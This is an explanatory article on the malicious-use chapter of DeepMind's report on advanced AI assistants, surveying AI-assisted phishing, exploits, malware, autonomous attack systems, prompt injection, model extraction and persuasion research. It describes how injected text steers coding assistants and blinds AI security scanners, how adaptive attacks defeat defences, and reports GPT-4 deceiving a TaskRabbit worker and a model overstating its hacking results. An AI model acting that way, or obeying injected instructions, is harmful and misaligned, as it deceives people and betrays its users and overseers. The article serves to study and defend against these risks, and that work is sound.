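# Malicious uses of AI assistants in Google DeepMind's report "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants"

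## What does the report mean by malicious use, and why would assistants change it?

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) examines the benefits and risks of AI systems that plan and act for people. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published the report in April 2024. Most of its 57 authors are from DeepMind or Google Research, with others from universities and research institutes. Its twenty chapters cover topics from value alignment and privacy to economic and environmental effects. Chapter 8, by Mikel Rodriguez, Andrew Trask, Vijay Bolina, Geoff Keeling and Iason Gabriel, deals with people who would use such assistants to do harm.

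The report defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that people address in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. In Chapter 2's example of a restaurant booking, the assistant asks what food the user likes, checks the calendar for clashes, searches the web, offers options and then fills in the restaurant's form.

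The report's definition of an assistant is functional, so it depends on what developers intend a system to do rather than on what the system manages to do. It is also "non-moralised", which means that a system doesn't have to pass an ethical test to qualify. An assistant that competently plans a burglary for a burglar still fully meets the definition. Limits on misuse therefore have to come from elsewhere, and Gabriel and Keeling supply them in Chapter 5, on value alignment. They argue that the developer and society, as well as the user, have claims on how an assistant behaves, and conclude that assistants should be loyal to their users but not too loyal.

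Gabriel and colleagues call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is sociotechnical because they study a technology together with the people and institutions around it. It is speculative because many of the systems they discuss did not yet exist. In early 2024 the most capable assistants open to the public were mainly chatbots that took in text and gave text back. A year later the gap had narrowed, and *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (Google Workspace, 2025) listed several Google products that could act on a user's behalf. Gabriel and colleagues argue that anyone who waits for certainty about a technology's effects will probably be too late to change them.

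"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" acknowledges in Chapter 1 that its list of risks is unlikely to be exhaustive, that a project tied to one moment will miss dangers that show up later, and that a group made up mostly of subject experts is likely to have blind spots. It also invites experiments to test its many "empirical conjectures", a good number of which are in Chapter 8. That chapter reports no experiments of its own and doesn't estimate how likely any misuse is or how much damage it would do. Its evidence comes from other people's demonstrations and incident reports, and the rest is reasoning from what assistants can do. Rodriguez and colleagues write of "confirming" that assistants are uniquely placed to enable some kinds of misuse, but they support this claim with an argument rather than a test.

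### Malicious use and malicious abuse

Rodriguez and colleagues define malicious use as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, whether or not the conduct is a crime. Malicious abuse is the exploitation of an AI system itself, for example by manipulating it, corrupting the data it learns from or stealing the information it holds. A fraudster who has an assistant write to victims is engaged in malicious use. The assistant does what its user wants, and the victims are third parties. Hiding an instruction in a web page so that a stranger's assistant reads it and forwards the stranger's mail is malicious abuse, and the victim is the assistant's owner.

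*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* credits the terms malicious "use" and "abuse" to Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 authors that grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. This gives them slightly too much credit, because they define only malicious use. Their definition is loose, taking in all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and it covers both attackers who use AI and attackers who compromise someone else's AI. The two words were paired later, in the title of a joint report on criminal uses of AI by Europol, the UN crime research institute UNICRI and the security company Trend Micro, which UNICRI (2020) announced. Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter (2022) then listed uses and abuses separately. Their uses include hacking and social engineering, and their abuses include membership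 inference, which is working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, still puts attacks on AI and harmful misuse in separate sub-groups. It keeps both apart from unintentional failures because it treats threat modelling and quality assurance as different disciplines. The DeepMind report also separates accidents, which it leaves to Chapter 7. In practice, one person may both attack a model and misuse it in a single sitting. Jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's safety restrictions, is an attack on the model, and *Researchers Provide Taxonomy of Gen AI Misuse* (THE Journal, 2024) listed it under the compromise of AI systems. But people often jailbreak a model so that they can then use it for harm.

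### Changes in degree and in kind

Rodriguez and colleagues first concede that adversaries do not need AI to mount widespread cyberattacks, steal troves of data, interfere in elections or spread falsehoods widely. The effect of assistants therefore has to be measured against what attackers already do without them. They argue that AI can change misuse in degree, by making an existing practice cheaper, faster, larger or easier, and in kind, by making new practices possible.

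This idea builds on earlier work by Brundage and colleagues, who expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks. They expected existing threats to expand because AI systems are efficient, scalable and easy to spread. An AI system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could, and scalable if adding computing power or making more copies gets more of the task done. AI systems spread easily because attackers can obtain software and scientific findings much more easily than hardware. As a result, more people can carry out attacks, they can attack more often, and more victims become worth attacking. Brundage and colleagues add that AI can make people more willing to attack by keeping them anonymous and psychologically distant from their victims.

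The report's main illustration is spear phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages tailored to one person or organisation. Ordinary phishing has a very low success rate but is profitable because attackers send so many messages. Spear phishing works better but takes skilled labour for every target. An attacker who can automate that labour can send tailored messages in bulk.

New threats may arise because AI can do things that people cannot, such as choosing the flight path of every drone in a swarm, or that most people cannot, such as convincingly imitating another person's voice. Attackers may also exploit weaknesses that AI systems have and humans lack. Brundage's group expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI.

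The distinction between a change in degree and a change in kind is blurry. Brundage and colleagues classify mass spear phishing as an expansion of existing threats, but also say it was infeasible when they wrote. If costs fall far enough, the result is an attack that nobody has seen before. Rodriguez and colleagues do not sort their threats into these two categories. Malicious abuse of assistants, such as hijacking them, is perhaps the clearest change in kind, because it can't happen without assistants.

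There was little evidence of real attackers using AI in either 2018 or 2023. In 2018 Brundage's group knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack. According to Chapter 8, some adversaries had begun to adopt generative AI by 2023, but the chapter's footnote cites a post by Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, which described that use as limited. The chapter's argument is therefore a forecast based on four capabilities that developers were then adding to chatbots.

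### The four capabilities

A text-only chatbot produces text that a person must then act on. Tool use can let the assistant act without that person. Developers connect the model to other software through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. The model writes a request, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result. An assistant connected this way can search several websites and combine what it finds. It can also take actions on those sites, such as submitting a form, sending a message or starting a payment.

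Rodriguez and colleagues pay particular attention to code interpreters, which let an assistant run the code it writes. A chatbot can give an attacker a script, but an assistant with an interpreter can also run it, read the error message and try again, and each script that works adds to what the assistant can do. The researchers think an interpreter needs safeguards even when it runs in a sandbox, which is meant to isolate code from the rest of a system.

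Multimodality means handling images, audio and video as well as text. The chapter's entry on this capability is brief and ends with a general warning about privacy and security, but later passages add detail. Someone tracking a person could have an assistant match photographs, recordings and written records. Someone faking an event could have one make pictures and sound to support the story, and someone trying to subvert an assistant could do so through more kinds of input.

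A person using a weaker system must know the steps of a scheme and ask for them one at a time, but an assistant that is better at reasoning and planning may need only the goal. In 2024 the relevant technique was chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Rodriguez's group expected future models to do this by default.

Chapter 3 gives an example of a model that needed people's help to carry out its plan. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 could get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The model planned to use a CAPTCHA-solving service but could not set one up, because doing so also required solving CAPTCHAs. With some hints from the researchers, it apparently deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving one. A model that was better at planning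 would need less help from people.

Memory comes either from a larger context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once, or from a separate store that the model consults. A chatbot with neither starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. An assistant with memory can keep up a correspondence for weeks and recall what each person wrote, which is as useful to scammers as it is to sales teams. Rodriguez and colleagues worry more about two other effects. A store of personal details is a privacy risk, and a system that changes with what it remembers may no longer behave as it did when it was tested. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* also lists memory poisoning, the planting of harmful material in the store, among the ways agents create more targets for attackers.

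Chapter 8 also warns that the four capabilities will get harder to assess in isolation. An assistant needs both planning and tools to carry out a series of actions by itself. Memory adds little to a system that does nothing between conversations, but it lets an assistant with planning and tools pursue a plan for a month. A tester who examines each capability alone may find four modest risks and miss the larger risk from combining them. Even if each capability is treated as either present or absent, there are sixteen combinations to examine, and the risk also depends on which tools the assistant has and where it runs. The same model poses a different risk in a sandbox than in a company's email system.

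Rodriguez and colleagues concede that nobody can predict exactly how each added capability will affect malicious use, but they consider it clear that wider capabilities bring wider security concerns. That is hard to dispute. However, they don't say how much the concerns would grow, and people who defend systems can use the same four capabilities, so the net effect is uncertain.

### One errand done three ways

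A harmless task shows where an assistant removes the need for human labour and skill. Chapter 4 describes a scientist whose assistant emails potential collaborators about an experiment and adds those who accept to the laboratory booking. Suppose the scientist has fifty people to approach.

| Step | By hand | With a text-only chatbot | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research each person | The scientist finds and reads their papers and web pages | The scientist finds the pages and pastes them in; the chatbot summarises them | The assistant searches, reads and keeps notes |
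| Write to them | The scientist drafts each letter, perhaps in a second language | The chatbot drafts; the scientist copies the text into an email and sends it | The assistant drafts and sends from the scientist's account |
| Follow up | The scientist keeps a list, remembers who is silent and writes again | The scientist keeps the list and pastes each reply back in for an answer | The assistant watches for replies, answers them and updates the booking |

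In an invented example, each person takes half an hour of research, twenty minutes of writing and ten minutes of follow-up by hand, or fifty hours for all fifty people. If the chatbot cuts research to twenty minutes and writing to five, the total is still about 29 hours. With the assistant, the scientist spends ten minutes on the instruction and perhaps a minute checking each letter, or one hour in total. If the scientist stops checking, a thousand letters take no more of the scientist's time than fifty.

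The chatbot mostly removes the need for skill. Somebody who writes badly, or who doesn't share the recipient's language, can now send a good letter, but must still copy text from one window to another. The assistant does that work too, so the human time needed barely grows with the number of recipients.

Spear phishing, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, takes nearly the same work as the scientist's task. The fraudster picks targets, researches their social and professional networks, and writes something plausible. The two tasks may be impossible to tell apart step by step, since each consists of reading public pages and sending polite emails. Chapter 4 also leaves open whether an assistant writing to third parties should identify itself as an AI or may pass, in some minimal way, for its user. This is a question of etiquette and consent when the user is a scientist, but a fraudster would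 need the assistant to pass for its user.

### The chapter's list of threats

From these capabilities Rodriguez and colleagues go on to five groups of threat:

- offensive cyber operations, in which assistants help attackers break into or damage computer systems;
- "adversarial AI", meaning attacks on the assistants themselves;
- harmful content at scale, including fraud and fake or non-consensual images;
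- authoritarian surveillance and censorship;
- delegation to malicious controllers, where people rely on an assistant that somebody else really directs and uses against them.

The second group is malicious abuse and the others are malicious use. The chapter's synopsis names only the first three groups, and its conclusion adds surveillance and censorship, but neither mentions delegation. That omission is odd because Rodriguez's group call delegation "a whole new form of malicious use", the chapter's plainest claim of a change in kind. They add that it might break no law, need not violate any terms of service and may be difficult even to recognise. It is also the only group that need not involve anything that looks like an attack.

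## How can assistants help attackers break into computer systems, and be attacked themselves?

Rodriguez and colleagues claim that assistants let attackers send tailored phishing messages in bulk, make software flaws easier to find, and let people with little skill produce malicious code.

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" predicts that defenders will benefit from the same abilities that help attackers. An assistant that can spot mistakes in code is useful to the programmer who wrote it, and one that can read network logs can speed up the response to a break-in.

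### Tailored phishing

Rodriguez's group expects that an assistant will learn from ordinary correspondence how a colleague or a bank writes, and then write messages in the same style. These messages can add urgency or fear so that recipients act before thinking.

Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 101 people, divided into four groups, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. In the group that received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% in the group that received emails written by human experts. For the other two groups, an AI system searched the web for public information about each person, built a profile and wrote the email. When the system worked alone, 54% clicked, and when a person could correct its work, 56% did. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

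With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the 54% figure is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The study therefore can't show that AI and experts perform exactly the same, but the gap between 54% and 12% is unlikely to be due to chance. Clicking a link also doesn't mean that someone gave up a password. Still, matching the expert is enough to make AI useful to an attacker who wants to write many messages.

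A later study, *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (Hoxhunt, 2025), compared AI agents with human attackers at Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. The AI was 31% less effective than the humans in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in alarming results, but the trend is plausible, and models have improved a great deal since then.

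Real attackers prepare in this way. The May 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a series of reports on how attackers use AI, describes people asking models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies so that they can write better phishing messages to staff with access to valuable systems. These observations show that attackers do this research, but not how often victims fall for the messages.

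Language models can also help defenders detect phishing. Heiding's team asked several models to judge whether emails were suspicious, and the best caught about 97% of the phishing emails without flagging a legitimate one. The test was small, though, and the model may do worse against attackers who can try their messages on it first.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software. The most prized exploits use zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that finding these by hand takes so much money and ingenuity that only states and technically sophisticated groups use them. AI assistants can also help with penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises a simulated attack on its own systems. Citing a work from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Rodriguez and colleagues judged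 that these assistants could handle only easy and medium tasks. They expected the tools to improve and to help novices as well as professionals.

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. Several prominent criminal groups had planned a mass attack through a flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. The flaw let them skip two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. GTIG warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

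GTIG suspects AI was involved because of the script's style. The script was full of explanatory comments, followed textbook formatting, and included a severity score that a model had apparently made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, although GTIG has "high confidence" that AI supported both. An attacker still needed a valid username and password to use the exploit.

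This type of flaw fits what models are good at. Traditional tools for finding flaws look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. In this case the program ran normally, but its developer had written in an exception that contradicted the security check. Noticing that requires reading the code and working out what the developer meant to do. GTIG considers the best models increasingly capable of this, but says they struggle with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

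The chapter's statement about zero-days is now out of date, but the main change GTIG saw in 2026 came from n-day vulnerabilities, which the software's maker has already disclosed and fixed, rather than from new zero-days. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can find where the hole was, and models speed up that comparison. Attackers can then exploit the hole on each user's machine until that user installs the update.

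Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as covered in Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026), reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, or almost 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or under 11 a month.

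Zero-days also rose. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) reports that GTIG counted 90 in 2025, or about eight a month, and Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports 22 for August 2026 alone. One month is weak evidence of a trend, however, and GTIG attributes the year's increase to the fast exploitation of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The totals also don't show how much of the rise AI caused. GTIG says only that attackers may find it easier to turn fixes into exploits than to hunt for unknown flaws.

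When AI helps defenders find flaws, it can also help attackers. In one case from February, an autonomous research agent run by a security company found a serious flaw in widely used remote-access software. Greig reports that GTIG saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more within seven. Finding more flaws gives attackers more fixes to study, and a fix protects only those who have installed it. Google also uses AI agents to find and repair flaws automatically, which makes fixes quicker to write but doesn't by itself get them installed on systems such as a hospital's server.

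Tests of the models themselves show a similar split between finding flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in discovering them was unclear. If that is right, Mythos improved most at exploiting flaws, the skill that matters most to people attacking known ones.

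### Malicious code

The chapter's third claim is that people who can't program will be able to get malicious code from an assistant, and that AI can help malware avoid detection. On the first point, Rodriguez and colleagues cite threads about getting such code from AI, which the security company Check Point found on underground forums in 2023. On the second, older antivirus programs recognise malware by its signature, a pattern in the code that analysts have seen before, so malware that keeps changing its code is harder to catch. In a 2023 proof of concept, a harmless-looking program contacted an AI model each time it ran and received freshly written malicious code.

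Something similar turned up in real attacks about two years later. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that malware in active operations was using AI while it ran. One program, which queried Google's Gemini model for new ways to disguise its own code, was still experimental. Another, which stole passwords and access tokens, was already in use, and GTIG found that it searched for more secrets with AI tools installed on the victim's computer.

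By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had examined Android malware that used Gemini to operate the phone. The malware sent Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini returned the place to tap or swipe. This malware could, at least in principle, pursue a goal on screens its author had never seen, whereas an ordinary malicious app needs its author to anticipate every screen or a person to steer it.

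If malware of this kind depends on a company's model, the company can cut it off, a weakness the chapter doesn't discuss. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the Android program, but the attackers had prepared for this by designing the program so that they could replace its access keys remotely. A model's developer can't cut off malware that runs the model on the victim's machine or the attacker's own server.

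AI also helps attackers hide malware in simpler ways. In malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations, GTIG found useless code that a model had apparently added as padding. One program contained 32 checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time, which served only to make it look like routine administrative software.

The evidence that AI gives unskilled people abilities they lacked is weaker. Many of the users GTIG describes are state-linked groups or established criminals who could already write malware. They most often use models to look things up and fix errors. Cases where AI ran much of the attack provide better evidence on this question.

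### How much of an attack AI can run

A break-in has several stages, and AI matters most where it makes a demanding stage easy. Rodriguez, the lead author of Chapter 8, developed this idea into a method with Popa, Flynn and colleagues (2025) in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They used GTIG's catalogue of more than 12,000 real attempts, from 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks. From these and other records, they derived seven typical attack patterns. They then asked which stages of each pattern require the most time, money or skill, and where AI could reduce what attackers need.

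Suppose, to invent an example, that an attack takes five hours of research, forty hours to build an exploit and five hours to deliver it. An AI that halves the research time saves two and a half of the fifty hours, while one that halves the exploit-building time saves twenty. An AI could therefore make impressive progress on a test of research skills and still save an attacker little time.

Rodriguez's team built 50 new test challenges covering different stages of an attack. They argued that existing tests neglected some stages where AI could help a lot, such as avoiding detection and keeping access to a system after breaking in. In early 2025 they concluded that the models available then were unlikely, on their own, to give attackers breakthrough abilities. This fits what GTIG was seeing at the time. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* describes attackers in early 2025 as using AI mainly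 to be more productive and largely failing to gain new offensive capabilities from it.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected an espionage campaign in mid-September and attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's coding assistant against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion.

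Goodin (2025) collected some of the doubts of outside experts in the Ars Technica article *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*. The attackers broke into only a few of the thirty targets, and they relied on freely available tools that defenders already knew. Security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for others to check. Anthropic reported that the model overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so people had to verify its results. The 80 to 90% figure is also the model's share of the labour, which reveals little about who made the important decisions, and a few human decisions can determine whether an intrusion succeeds.

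GTIG's September 2026 update, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, describes a campaign in which criminals broke into an organisation's cloud account and used it to steal login details from others. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that they used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions, and planned, built and ran the whole campaign in less than six hours. The system looked for targets, fixed its own errors and changed its internet addresses with little help. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that it collected thousands of credentials and that the attackers worked at a scale usually associated with larger and better-resourced groups. This partly supports the chapter's claim about skill, though nobody has said how skilled these criminals were.

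In September GTIG still had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous series of attack stages against real targets, but by November it had. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that GTIG found on an exposed server. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each fix, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it, without a person involved between steps. The server also held data stolen from victims. The operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

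The find is important, but the system's settings included a comment describing it as a pilot. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) points out that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. The article also quotes GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, who says attackers are mostly still going after known, unfixed problems, only much faster and at much larger scale. GTIG adds that today's autonomous attack systems leave many traces, which makes them easier to catch, and that defenders are having to sort through many AI-written exploits that don't work.

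The same report shows that attackers now use free, open-source versions of the AI penetration-testing tools that the chapter rated as fit for easy and medium tasks. On November 13 the FBI warned that attackers had used one of them since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Markovic says these tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics based on how the target responds. The tasks they perform in real attacks may not be much harder than before, but more people can now use the tools to carry them out.

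GTIG, the main source for these developments, is part of Google, which sells security services and AI. It has unusual access because it can see misuse of Gemini and its Mandiant colleagues investigate break-ins. But it sees only the attackers who use Google's products, attack Mandiant's clients or leave a server exposed, all of which careful attackers do less often.

### Attacks on the assistant itself

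Ordinary hacking usually exploits a programmer's mistake, which the programmer can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that "adversarial AI" attacks instead exploit weaknesses inherent in how models work and how developers connect them to other software. Jailbreaks, for instance, phrase requests in ways that a model's training did not prepare it to refuse, and developers then try to fix these weaknesses.

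Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text, including the user's request, the developer's rules and any web page the assistant opens. Someone who controls the page can include an instruction, and the model may follow it as though it came from the user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't interact with the assistant and only has to put the text where the assistant will probably read it.

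The chapter compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which a person types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name. The comparison explains the idea well but makes prompt injection look easier to prevent than it is. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by telling the database which part of a request is a command and which part is data. Language models don't separate the two as firmly. Developers can train a model to distrust instructions in web pages, which makes it less likely to obey them, but it still might.

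The damage a successful prompt injection does depends on which tools the assistant can use. A text-only chatbot that reads a web page containing malicious instructions may give its user a false answer, which the user can ignore, but an assistant with access to email, files and a code interpreter may send the user's files to a stranger. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expected injections to become more serious as developers connected assistants to more software. They cited demonstrations in which attackers took remote control of a model, stole data through it or kept control of it over time.

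Criminals have since begun to do this, and coding assistants have been an attractive target because they can run programs. GTIG's September findings include a group that broke into widely shared software packages, which programmers download and build into their own products. Mitchell describes how the group's malware left files in project folders that pushed AI coding assistants into running the attackers' scripts. The malware also contained text meant to make AI security scanners fail or skip the malicious part. This is a problem for using AI to defend AI systems, because the model doing the checking also has to read the attacker's text. ITPro reports that the group also altered package descriptions so that assistants would recommend malicious packages to developers.

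Published defences have done poorly against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, as a real attacker would, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Newer models may well resist better, but the results are a reason to distrust low attack success rates measured only on a fixed list of known attacks. They are also a reason to limit what an assistant can do after it reads untrusted content, since that protects the user even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

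### Stolen data, models and access

Rodriguez and colleagues discuss attempts to recover a model's private training data, such as the medical records used to train a diagnostic system, or to copy the model itself. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The developer can't simply block questions, because users need the model to answer them. The chapter describes this as a tension between offering access and keeping the model confidential.

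The reported scale of extraction grew quickly in 2026. In February, PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used* described one campaign of over 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning. By September, Google was reporting regular coordinated campaigns against its models, some with more than 100 million prompts covering images, sound and video as well as text. These counts measure effort rather than the quality of the copy, and some of the growth may reflect better detection.

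Google (2026) attributed the frequent extraction attempts it had seen by February to private companies around the world, which may find it cheaper to copy a competitor's model than to develop their own. By then, it had seen no direct attacks on leading models by the state-linked groups it tracks.

Attackers can also steal a model as they would any other valuable file. Mitchell describes attackers who broke into a healthcare organisation, took drug research and a proprietary AI model, and threatened to release them unless it paid. Others took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that makes AI media tools, also for extortion. Companies can guard against such theft with the protections they already use for trade secrets.

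Criminals also steal access to AI services. Average black-market prices for accounts with AI assistants and coding tools more than doubled during 2026, and some password-stealing malware now looks for the settings files where coding assistants store their access keys. In one intrusion, the attacker entered a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested more computing power, leaving the company to pay for it. A stolen account is also in someone else's name, which makes it harder for the AI provider to tell who is using the model.

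## How can assistants be used to deceive, defraud, watch or steer people?

Rodriguez and colleagues give three reasons to expect more harmful content from assistants. Models can now make text, images, audio and video that pass for human work, produce them cheaply, and tailor them to one person. The argument is mostly about cost, and the chapter's entries on all three end with the remark that assistants can do the work "much more cheaply and efficiently". For example, propagandists who once had to hire speakers of a foreign language can now use a model instead.

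In Chapter 16, on misinformation, Gabriel and colleagues describe "weaponised misinformation agents", assistants that a propagandist controls and that talk to people one at a time. People are more likely to believe a falsehood they have heard several times, and corrections then do less to change their minds. An assistant that someone consults every day therefore has a better chance of persuading them than a post they scroll past once.

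Such assistants could also run fake grassroots campaigns by themselves. The tactic predates modern AI; in 2017 an industry group sent millions of comments under false or stolen names to a US consultation on internet regulation. Campaigns run through private conversations would be harder for outsiders to spot. Researchers can search public posts for repeated wording, but they can't see what an assistant tells its user, and the assistant can word each message differently.

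Chapter 16 acknowledges that researchers have not settled whether online misinformation shapes political beliefs, or whether it does so differently from older media, and that some think others have exaggerated how common it is. The chapter's direct evidence about AI is also thin. In one test it cites, campaigners got models to write persuasive misinformation in 78 of 100 attempts, but this does not show that anyone would believe it.

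### How persuasive are assistants?

Much better evidence on persuasion now comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science. It reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Models told to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points more than the control.

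Conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which supports Chapter 16's concern about one-to-one contact. But the claims that persuaded people were often wrong. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive. The number of claims seems to matter more than whether they are true, so a propagandist may gain little from lying on purpose.

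*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. It lost its advantage when the researchers made it write at human length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were wrong barely correlated with whether participants felt the speaker had made things up.

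When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Since a single conversation had little lasting effect, the repeated contact that worries Gabriel and colleagues could matter a great deal. None of these experiments tested one assistant trying to influence the same person for months.

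Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults talked to models about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised. A campaign could therefore gain a lot by using AI to get existing sympathisers to act, even if it changed nobody's opinion.

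The researchers in all three studies paid participants and doubt that many people would sit through such conversations unpaid. Somebody who controls an assistant that people already use has their attention from the start, which a propagandist would otherwise have to win first.

### Does personalisation matter?

Personalisation increases an assistant's persuasiveness less than Rodriguez and colleagues supposed, at least for political arguments. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that included age, ideology and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point, while telling a model to use facts increased it by 2.3 points.

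The best-known result on the other side comes from a debate experiment with 900 people, which *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises. GPT-4 with personal data about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without such data. If the human had a 50% chance, GPT-4 would have about a 64% chance. The comparison changes both the speaker and the data, so it can't show how much the data contributed.

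Findings on personalised messages also conflict. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites work in which messages tailored to personality or values worked better than generic ones, alongside large studies that found little benefit. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of personalisation. Evidence was also scarce until recently, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly implemented personalisation.

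Personal details probably help fraudsters more than propagandists, because a fraudulent email has to look as if it came from someone with a reason to write, and a political argument doesn't. In the phishing experiment by Heiding's team, tailored emails did far better than generic ones. But an assistant with years of someone's correspondence might find arguments that a model with a handful of facts would miss.

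### What influence operations have done with AI

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online threats, produced the first large count of misuse after the DeepMind report. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Nearly nine in ten involved people using AI systems for harm rather than attacking the systems. Shaping public opinion was the most common goal, at 27%, ahead of making money from products or services at 21% and fraud at 18%. Most of the tactics needed little technical skill. The percentages cover only incidents that reached the press, so they probably over-represent fake videos of politicians and miss less visible frauds.

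Two years later, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw people from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia using AI to make political material, including satire and printed posters. The group said in its May 2026 report that these efforts had produced no "breakthrough capabilities" and that it had not found the resulting content in circulation. Separately, it found videos from Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, that apparently used cloned voices of real journalists. The campaign had long impersonated news organisations by using their branding, and voice cloning improved the impersonation.

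OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind two similar operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. They recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they worked for and who seem to have written much of the centre's published material. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, among other things. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian network used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles.

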